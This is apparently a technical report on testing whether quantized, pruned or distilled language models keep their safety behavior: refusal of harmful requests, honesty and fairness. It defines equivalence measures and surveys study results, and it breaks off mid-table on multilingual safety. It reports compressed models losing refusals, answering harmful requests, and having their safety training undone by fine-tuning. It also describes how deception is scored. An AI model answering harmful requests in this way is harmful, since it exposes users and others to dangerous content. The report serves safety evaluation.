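# Verifying that compressed, quantized or distilled models keep their safety-relevant behavior

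## What quantization, pruning and distillation change in a model

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or cheaper to run. Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, pruning removes some of them, and distillation trains a second, usually smaller network to imitate the first. All three methods are routine. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) notes that most users of llama.cpp, a community-built program that many people use to run language models on their own computers, run quantized versions.

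Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests and answer honestly, and they test for both. Often they test the original network, called the reference model, while the public uses a compressed version. Whether the tested behavior carries over depends first on how compression changes the model's weights.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which mostly multiplies lists of numbers by large matrices. Training sets the entries of these matrices, called weights, which then stay the same for every user and prompt. The lists of numbers that pass through the layers, called activations, differ with each input. The software also stores two lists for each earlier token in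 each layer, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

The weights take up most of the memory a model uses. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) calculate in *GPTQ* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each. They compressed OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, to about 63 gigabytes by storing most of its weights in 3 bits each. The KV cache for 2,048 tokens needed about 9 more gigabytes, so the model and cache fitted on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor instead of five.

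### Rounding to a grid

The simplest kind of quantization lays an evenly spaced grid over a group of weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. For b bits, a common recipe, which Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, set out along with its variants, is:

s = (largest absolute value in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

new weight = s × round(w / s)

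The quantized file stores each weight w as a small integer, round(w / s), along with one scale s for each group of weights. The program multiplies the integers by s when it runs the model. With 4 bits, s is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, then s = 0.1, and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. If the same group also contains an outlier of 7.0, s rises to 1 and the 0.33 becomes 0.

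| Original weight | After rounding, s = 0.1 | After rounding, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Because of one large number, nearly all the values around it are lost in rounding. The rounding error can reach half a grid step, which is 0.05 in the middle column and 0.5 in the last. Removing a bit also increases the error, because it roughly doubles the step. In the usual approximation, which Kurt gives, this multiplies the variance of the error by about four.

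The standard defense against outliers is to give each small block of weights its own scale. The older formats in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, use blocks of 32, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only the 31 other weights in its block. The newer "K" formats group weights into super-blocks of 256 with several scales inside each. The extra scales take up space, which is why the nominally 4-bit format Q4_K_M uses about 4.5 bits per weight, as Kurt reports.

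Activations are harder to round than weights. They change with every input, so a scale that suits one text may suit another badly. In language models, a few tokens also produce activations so large that the rounding grid has to widen to cover them, which makes rounding coarser for all the rest. Song and colleagues point out that errors from rounding the KV cache may accumulate as the text grows, because the model reuses the rounded keys and values at every later step. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations and W4A4 when both have 4 bits. The term "4-bit model" can mean either, although they are quite different models to test.

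### After training or during it

Post-training quantization converts a finished model to lower precision without further training. It is the dominant approach for large language models because quantization methods that involve training scale poorly to them, according to *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025). Some conversions need only the model and the name of a target format. The GGUF files that Kurt tested were made this way from a 16-bit file.

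Other methods run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model to estimate which rounding errors matter. GPTQ uses 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from randomly crawled websites. It goes through a layer's weight matrix column by column, rounding some weights and then adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the error. A weight may therefore end up at a grid point other than the one nearest its original value. The benefit is large at low precision. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and found 8.34 for OPT-175B at 16 bits. Plain rounding to 3 bits raised it to about 7,300, while GPTQ at 3 bits raised it to 8.68.

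*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small share of weights matters far more than the rest, and that these weights can be identified by the size of the activations they multiply. In a 3-bit version of the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, leaving 1% of the weight channels unrounded cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.39, close to the unquantized model's 10.86. Mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same while reducing the rounding error on those channels. Scaling by a factor of 2 alone lowered the 3-bit model's perplexity to 11.92.

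Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is still learning. The training program keeps full-precision weights, rounds a copy of them for each forward pass, and updates the full-precision ones. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stall learning, so the program usually computes gradients as if no rounding had taken place. This method can recover accuracy that post-training methods lose at very low precision. But the model has also had more training, on a new dataset, so any difference in its behavior could come from either the extra training or the rounding.

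### Removing parts, or training a replacement

Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) defines it as the problem of finding, among the networks that fit a given budget, the one with the highest accuracy on a chosen dataset. If that dataset contains no dangerous requests, a neuron that is active only on such requests could look redundant. Setting single weights to zero does not change the shape of the matrices. Removing a neuron makes one matrix narrower and changes the input of the next layer, so the pruned network's parts no longer correspond one-to-one with those of the reference model.

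Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 trained smaller models on synthetic data labeled by large ones, and to Hinton and colleagues, who in 2015 recast it as matching the teacher's output probabilities. At each position, the teacher gives a probability p(j) to every possible next token j, and the student gives q(j). Training reduces a divergence between the two, typically the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all j of p(j) × log(p(j) / q(j)). It becomes large when q(j) is close to zero for a token with high p(j). Often the student's developer has only the teacher's text, for instance because the teacher is available only through a company's interface. Each target is then a single sampled token instead of a full set of probabilities, and distillation becomes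 ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The student's weights need not correspond to the teacher's at all. The student may have fewer or narrower layers. Even two networks of identical shape that compute the same function can have very different weights, because reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the output. A single layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. *Model Merging* (2026) gives this as a major reason why models that learned the same function can have weights that look far apart. Plain rounding, by contrast, leaves each weight in its original position.

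Distillation training also doesn't make the student's outputs match the teacher's exactly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students of the same design, which could in principle have copied their teachers perfectly. A tiny network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. A larger network, trained on a harder set of photographs, agreed with its teacher far less often, mainly because the optimization was difficult. Agreement also stayed below 100% throughout the later experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

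*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that, for language models, how closely a student agrees with its teacher correlates only weakly with how well it performs. Good benchmark scores are thus poor evidence that a student resembles its teacher. A student can also differ from its teacher in a predictable direction. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that a student which has converged under the forward divergence is on average more uncertain than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains on the training data.

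### Which behaviors are at stake, and how a reply becomes a rate

Five behaviors come up again and again in tests of compressed models and in safety testing generally.

| Behavior | What the tester sends | What the tester counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | Requests for dangerous or abusive content | Unsafe answers |
| Not refusing harmless ones | Innocent requests, often with alarming words in them | Refusals |
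| Truthfulness | Questions that invite a popular misconception | True answers |
| Not deceiving | Situations that reward a false statement | Statements that contradict the model's own belief |
| Fairness | Questions and remarks about social groups | Biased answers, or unequal treatment |

A model's reply is free text, so a judge has to label it. The judge can be a list of keywords, a person or, most often now, another language model with written instructions. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models label each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. They measured over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts a model refused, and harmful compliance as the share of toxic prompts it answered unsafely. Across 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one benchmark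 and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. A single refusal rate that mixes harmless and toxic prompts is therefore close to useless as a safety measure.

Reported rates also depend on which replies are counted in the denominator. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) divides unsafe replies by the replies with a settled label, but divides refusals by all replies. If 100 replies contain 10 unsafe ones, 80 safe ones and 10 that nobody could classify, the unsafe rate is 11.1% when the unclassified replies are excluded and 10% when they are included. This matters especially for compression, because heavy compression can make a model produce gibberish. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) put such replies in a separate "error" category and told their human raters to treat them as neither safe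 nor unsafe.

Deception is the hardest of the five to score, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) handles this by asking about the same fact in two ways. A neutral question, repeated three times, establishes what the model believes, and a second prompt pressures it to say something else, for example in a press statement. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, while one that matches a mistaken belief counts as inaccurate but honest. Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief do not count as lies, so a model that loses factual knowledge through compression could appear more honest.

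Judge models make mistakes. Kharinaev and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human raters 92% of the time. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a study of refusal, truthfulness and bias, found that two judge models agreed with each other on 89.9% of 11,470 replies. If compression changes a score by only two or three percentage points, judge errors could account for the change unless they affect both models equally. Judges can do far worse on prompts built to trick the model under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-checked labels and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average.

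### What compression methods optimize

None of these rates appears in the usual compression objectives. GPTQ chooses rounded weights Ŵ to minimize the squared difference between WX and ŴX, where W is a layer's original weights and X is the activations from the calibration text. AWQ also minimizes the change in a layer's output. Pruning, as Li and colleagues formulate it, maximizes accuracy on a dataset, and distillation minimizes a divergence averaged over prompts the developer chose. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls such objectives "fundamentally unaware" of the behavior that safety training adds.

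The objective sums the compressed model's error relative to the reference model over the calibration text, and a sample of random web pages will contain few requests for dangerous help and even fewer refusals. A method can therefore score very well on the objective and still leave its worst errors on inputs where a small shift turns a refusal into an answer. Frantar and colleagues measured only standard accuracy metrics such as perplexity, and their ethics statement called for a thorough study of the effect on other measures, particularly bias.

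Wee and colleagues change the quantization objective. Their objective pulls the quantized model's probabilities toward those of the safety-trained model and pushes them away from those of the same model before safety training, mainly on the tokens where the two models differ most. It uses an ordinary calibration set and does not refer to refusal explicitly, but it penalizes errors that undo the safety training more than other errors.

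## What it can mean for two models to behave the same

Anyone who claims that a compressed model "behaves the same" has to decide which differences from the reference model matter and how many inputs the claim covers. The claim can mean at least nine things.

| Sense | What has to hold | For which inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical outputs | The two models produce exactly the same output | Every input |
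| ε-equivalence | Their numerical outputs differ by less than ε | Every input in a stated region |
| Top-1 equivalence | They rank the same output first | Every input in a stated region |
| Equal output distributions | They give each possible reply the same probability | Every prompt |
| Total variation distance of at most τ | No event's probability differs by more than τ between them | Every prompt, or the average over prompts |
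| Prompt-by-prompt agreement | A judge gives both replies the same label | Every test prompt, or a stated share |
| Equal rates within a margin m | Their rates, for example of refusal, differ by at most m | The average over test prompts |
| Rate no worse than a margin m | The compressed model's rate is worse by at most m | The average over test prompts |
| Preservation of a named property | If the reference model has the property, so does the compressed model | Whatever inputs the property names |

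### Close numbers and equal top choices

ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence come from research on proving facts about small networks. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, define them for a reference network R, a second network C and a set of inputs. The networks are ε-equivalent if ‖R(x) − C(x)‖ < ε for every x in the set. The bars stand for some measure of how far apart two lists of outputs are, for instance the largest difference in any single entry. The networks are top-1 equivalent if, for every x in the set, the largest entry is in the same position in both lists. A single exception refutes either claim, which is why Li and colleagues loosen "every input" to a stated share of the inputs.

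Teuber and colleagues recommend ε-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and top-1 equivalence for classifiers, and they describe the latter as more relaxed. Identical outputs imply both kinds of equivalence, but neither kind implies the other.

Suppose the first token of a model's response to a harmful request begins either a refusal or an answer. The reference model gives these options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the compressed model gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Each probability differs by only 0.02, so the models meet the condition for ε = 0.03 at this prompt, but their most probable tokens differ. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the reference model always begins with a refusal and the compressed model always begins with an answer. If tokens are instead sampled according to their probabilities, the share of responses that begin with a refusal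 falls only from 51% to 49%.

If the reference model gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the compressed model gives 0.51 and 0.49, the top choice is the same, so greedy decoding picks the same token. With random sampling, however, the compressed model starts an answer 49% of the time instead of 1%. A proof of top-1 equivalence therefore gives little assurance about a model served with random sampling.

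ε-equivalence does guarantee the same top choice wherever the reference model's first choice leads the second by at least 2ε. The leader loses less than ε and no rival gains as much as ε, so the order cannot change. For probabilities there is a similar rule in terms of total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(j) − q(j)| over all tokens j. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top token can change only if this distance is at least half the reference model's lead. What the old leader loses and what the new one gains must together cover the lead, and neither can exceed the distance. In the first example the lead was 0.02 and the distance was 0.02, twice the minimum. In the second the lead was 0.98, so a change would have needed a distance of 0.49, and the actual distance was 0.48.

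This rule permits far more changes than compression causes in practice. Almeida Felicio compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies, giving each copy and its original the same preceding text at every position. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation distance, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. At an average distance of 0.05, then, about one top token in twenty changes. This pattern was observed in the models tested and isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. In a later test, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code.

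When figures come from different models or texts, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a worse guide than total variation distance to how many top tokens changed, though developers report it more often. In 10.8% of such comparisons, KL divergence was smaller for the copy that had changed more top tokens, compared with 1.3% for total variation distance. KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift in probabilities, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate its average. On math word problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, a few tokens do account for most of the divergence.

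A model does not always have a single top choice for the next token. With outputs in a common 16-bit format, the two highest-scoring tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and text. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule then determines which token the model writes.

### From next tokens to whole replies

Safety judges label whole replies, which can run to hundreds of tokens. If two models have the same top choice after every possible sequence of tokens, their replies to any given prompt will be identical under greedy decoding. Their first tokens match, so both models choose the second token from the same text, and so on through the reply. If a single token differs, the models are continuing different texts from then on, and the rest of their replies can differ too.

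When replies are sampled at random, the most useful measure of whether two models behave the same is the total variation distance between their distributions over whole replies. For a given prompt, this is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event, such as a judge labeling the reply unsafe. The average distance over a set of prompts therefore limits how far apart the models' expected unsafe rates can be. If the average is 0.02, those rates are within two percentage points of each other. The same limit applies to any judge that uses only the prompt and the reply, and to any behavior someone later decides to measure on those prompts.

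Having similar next-token distributions is a much weaker condition than having similar distributions over whole replies. If the distance is at most τ at every step, the distance between whole replies of n tokens can reach 1 − (1 − τ)^n, which is 0.87 for τ = 0.01 and 200 tokens. Almeida Felicio states explicitly that the per-token figures do not measure how changes compound in freely generated text.

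Two models with equal output distributions can still give different replies to the same prompt. A model that refuses a prompt half the time will disagree with a perfect copy of itself on half of all paired draws. Even without deliberate randomness, an answer may change because of different serving software, a restart or a different grouping of requests. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore report only the changed answers that quantization adds beyond these, using a method described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026). A test for identical outputs that doesn't account for these other changes could fail a model compared with itself.

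### Equal rates, different prompts

Two models can each refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts and still disagree on 20 of them. This happens if one model answers only prompts 1 to 10 and the other answers only prompts 91 to 100.

The practice of counting such changes in compressed language models goes back to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), though Almeida Felicio notes that Xu and colleagues defined a similar measure in 2021 for compressed versions of BERT, an earlier language model. Dutta and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Across seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call changes in either direction "flips". This report uses "flip" only for a refusal that turns into an answer, and "discordance" for changes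 in either direction. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20–40% on multiple-choice tasks.

A model that answers most questions correctly has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, but the gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often. When the model is wrong, its first choice tends to have a smaller lead over its second, so a small shift is more likely to change the answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model had an average lead of 0.76 on questions it answered correctly and 0.43 on the others. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming correct. These results don't show that gains and losses also cancel for refusals, which depends on how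 many harmful prompts lie just on each side of the line between refusing and answering.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original, each on a single task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. In a separate experiment, GPTQ and AWQ 4-bit versions of one model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 math problems. On 17.66% of the items, one version was right and the other wrong, and each version was the one that was right about half the time (9.12% and 8.54% of all items).

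Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relation as an identity:

compressed model's score = reference model's score + V × (2f − 1) / N

N is the number of prompts, V is the number on which the models' labels differ, and f is the share of those differences that are improvements. In the example of the 100 harmful prompts, V is 20 and f is one half, so the rate stays at 90%. If f were 0, the same 20 disagreements would lower the rate to 70%. The gap between two rates therefore can't exceed the discordance, but discordance can be large even when the gap is small or zero.

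Safety testers usually care more about lost refusals than new ones. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) defines two measures that count only lost refusals. One divides them by the number of all prompts, and the other by the number of prompts that the reference model refused. If a model refuses 10 of 100 harmful prompts before quantization and none after, the first measure is 10% and the second is 100%.

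A claim that two models have equal rates needs to state its margin, because any two rates are equal if the margin is wide enough. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. The rates also depend as much on the scoring method as on the model. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

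If two models' rates are equal within a margin, the compressed model's rate is also no worse than the original's by more than that margin. The reverse is not always true, because the compressed model may improve. If its refusal rate rises from 90% to 99%, it is no worse than the original, but the two rates are not equal within two points. Tolerances also add up. If a developer quantizes a model, then prunes it, then quantizes its KV cache, and each step lowers the refusal rate by at most two points, the final rate may be six points below the original. The same holds for ε and for total variation distance, so developers should always compare the compressed model with the original reference model.

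A named property can be as simple as "refuses at least 95% of these 1,000 requests, according to this judge". A compressed model can lose this property while staying within two percentage points of the reference model, for example if the reference model refuses 96% of the requests and the compressed model refuses 94%. It can also keep the property while falling by more than two points, for example from 99.9% to 95.5%.

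### Why sameness and safety come apart

A compressed model can behave the same as the original and still be unsafe, because it keeps the original's faults. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 450 harmful medical requests. Before compression, the models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Meditron-7B, which had extra training on medical text but no training to follow instructions, had the lowest rate. Its 8-bit version refused 10.0%, or 45 requests instead of 46. The keyword-based judge probably missed some of Meditron's refusals, but the model still complied with most of the requests at either precision. The paper calls 8-bit quantization "universally safe", meaning that it changed little, but the phrase is wrong as a description of how Meditron's 8-bit version responds to harmful requests.

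A model can be safe without matching its reference. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that moderate pruning made three chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The models kept their performance on standard benchmarks, and those that were safer to begin with benefited more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Some apparent gains are doubtful, though. Twagirayezu and Mitra report that the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.6% more of the medical requests than the original did, but they note that this may be a classifier error. More refusals can also mean that the model has become less useful. Kadadekar has a separate category, over-refusal, for versions whose refusal rate rises by at least five points while their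 quality falls by at least five.

Measures of distance don't reliably separate good changes from bad ones. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another on coding, mathematics and other tasks. Across all versions, those that diverged more from the reference tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the 17 and 16 versions closest to their references, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. Divergence in these versions still correlated with how many answers had changed (0.94 and 0.55), but it was a poor guide to whether they had changed for the better. The cutoff for "closest" is somewhat suspect because the researchers placed it where the correlation disappears, although they also repeated the analysis with a cutoff based on quality.

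In a starker case, reported by Almeida Felicio, two pruning methods moved the same small model equally far from its original and changed nearly the same share of top tokens. One method lowered the model's accuracy on math word problems by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8. Both studies concern capability, but the identity above holds for any yes-or-no label, including refusal.

Two models that match on one measure may also differ on another. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and format that Kadadekar tested, the quality of ordinary replies held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

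Whether a model counts as having kept its safety can depend on how the safety property is worded. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 420 harmful inputs to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that reads images and text, and sorted its replies into three groups.

| Reply | Original | After 50% pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent refusal | 39.0% | 22.0% |
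| Incoherent output | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Coherent harmful answer | 61.0% | 56.1% |

The pruned model easily meets the standard "gives no more harmful answers than before" but falls far short of "refuses as often as before". Most of its apparent improvement occurs because it can no longer write sensible replies.

### Is sameness still the best available target?

Specifying what a network should do is hard, but specifying that two networks are equivalent is comparatively easy, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). Nobody has a formal definition of a safe reply, for example. If developers have tested a reference model thoroughly and are satisfied with it, perhaps the sensible goal is to stay as close to it as possible. Dutta and colleagues take a similar view of compression in general. They argue that compression is meant to mimic the original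 model, so distance from the original is a better measure than accuracy.

The reply is persuasive for behaviors that nobody has thought to test. A small enough distance between two models' whole-reply distributions limits the change in every behavior on the prompts it covers, including behaviors that no named property describes. It also matters that expert testing takes months. Nikolić and colleagues count hundreds of published compressed versions of a single model, and nobody is going to repeat that testing on each one.

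But only the strict senses of sameness give this protection, and developers rarely have those. An average is much weaker. If the total variation distance between two models' replies averages 0.01 over 10,000 prompts, the models could agree perfectly on 9,900 prompts and behave completely differently on the other 100. If those 100 are the harmful requests, every refusal could be gone. To rule this out, a tester has to decide which requests are harmful and measure the distance on them separately. Choosing ε raises the same difficulty, because a shift of 0.02 is trivial for most tokens but decisive for a few.

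The reply also assumes that someone has shown the reference model to be safe, using prompts, judges and thresholds that required no formal definition of safety. If those tests were good enough to approve the reference model, a developer can run at least the automated ones on the compressed model too. Otherwise, a proof of equivalence shows only that the compressed model is as safe as a model whose safety is unknown.

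Requiring the two models to behave the same therefore makes the most sense for behaviors without a test, where a large distance between the models is a good reason to look more closely. Where a test exists, a one-sided requirement is better: the compressed model should refuse every harmful prompt that the reference model refuses, or all but a stated share of them. This still compares the compressed model with the reference model, but lets it improve. The requirement is too easy to satisfy on its own, because a model can pass by refusing everything or by producing only gibberish. The tester also has to set a limit on refusals of harmless prompts and count incoherent replies separately.

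## What quantization has been found to do to refusal and honesty

Safety tests of quantized language models give very different results. In some studies, a 4-bit version refuses as often as the reference model, or slightly more often. In others, it no longer refuses most of the requests that the reference model refuses, but still handles ordinary questions well. The results depend on the model, the quantization method, the number of bits and, to a surprising degree, how the judge treats odd replies.

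### Refusal when the weights are rounded

Kadadekar tested 45 compressed versions of six models, each with up to about 7 billion weights, on the same prompts. Thirty-four are GGUF files at 2 to 8 bits, and eleven are 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar measured quality with automatic scores such as BERTScore, which rates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer, and measured refusal on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. A version counts as "hidden-danger" if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. The nine versions mentioned earlier meet this definition, and a tenth, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, narrowly misses the quality threshold.

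| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
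| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ versions. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality along with their refusals, so an ordinary quality check would catch them. The GGUF files held up much better. In the Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 formats, the refusal rate according to a judge model never moved by more than 2.7 points, although Kadadekar's overall screening still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions. Q4_K_M uses about as many bits as AWQ and GPTQ, so the number of bits is a poor guide on its own.

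The most extreme rows are somewhat suspect. Rounding adds error, so an 8-point rise in a quality score suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the prompt format or the serving software. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ tests to an earlier set of GGUF tests, so the two sets may have differed in this way. The size of the losses also depends on the scoring. By the judge model's labels, no GPTQ version changed by more than 51.4 points, and no Q3_K_S version by more than 8.2, which is below the ten-point threshold. However, when Kadadekar had a second judge model relabel the replies, all ten versions stayed in their categories.

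The best evidence that ordinary 4-bit quantization often does little harm comes from Prasad and Pal's *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and had six judge models label about 322,000 replies. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. At 4 bits, this rate stayed level or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest increase, from 18.5% to 36.0%, was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with.

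Prasad and Pal also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1.0, their measure of decision instability reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed only modestly. High temperature and quantization did not systematically worsen each other's effects. For these models, the temperature setting posed a greater risk than 4-bit weights.

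Both studies include 4-bit AWQ, yet refusal rates fell by at least 15.9 points in three of Kadadekar's five AWQ versions, with little loss of quality. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict, since small models had the largest losses in both studies. The studies also use different measures, lost refusals in one and harmful answers in the other.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that no quantization method was the safest across all models, benchmarks and precisions. They tested 66 quantized versions of four models on four benchmarks, including their own set of 1,067 difficult questions, and had people label 4,268 replies. At 4 bits, a method called QUIK did well on a Llama model but badly on a Mistral model, where AWQ did best. Methods that include training could also weaken safety, and some did worse than plain post-training quantization.

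With those methods, the training itself may weaken refusal more than the lost precision does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 0.3% of AdvBench requests, and applied QLoRA, which rounds the weights and trains a small set of additional ones. After training on ten harmless conversations, the 4-bit version gave harmful answers to 42.3% of the requests. With ten harmful examples instead, the figure was 85.3%. But the 8-bit version trained on the harmless conversations still reached 41.7%. If lost precision were the main cause, doubling the number of bits should have lowered the rate much more.

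### Rounding only the KV cache

A company that serves a model can change its behavior by rounding the KV cache, even without touching the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tests this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. The 1,894 prompts include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and ordinary instructions. The main measure is the share of each model's original refusals that became answers after rounding.

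The researchers compared these flips with perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model. Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually follow in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(actual next token))

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gives to the right token. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by a factor of 1.03, so that probability fell by only about 3%, but the model answered 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had previously refused.

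| Model | Bits at which refusal collapses | Share of refusals lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% at 2 bits |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 | 98.4% at 2 bits |

Refusals can drop abruptly as bit width falls. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B mostly stopped distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones, rather than just becoming more compliant. It answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

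The largest losses can be easy for an operator to notice. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B was obviously broken, with perplexity up 1,803-fold and its score on a strict test of following instructions down from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral-7B's smaller loss is more worrying because it doesn't show up in the model's perplexity. Perplexity can also raise a false alarm. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0 at 3 bits, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

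Two caches with the same number of bits can also affect refusals differently, so "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for a safety claim. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can store the cache in either of two 8-bit floating-point formats. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the format that has more range and less precision, and 7.1% with the other. It lost 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit grid of evenly spaced values.

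### Losses in other languages

Most of these tests use English prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. It collected three replies to each request and measured the share that a judge model labeled safe.

| Model and language | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
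| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
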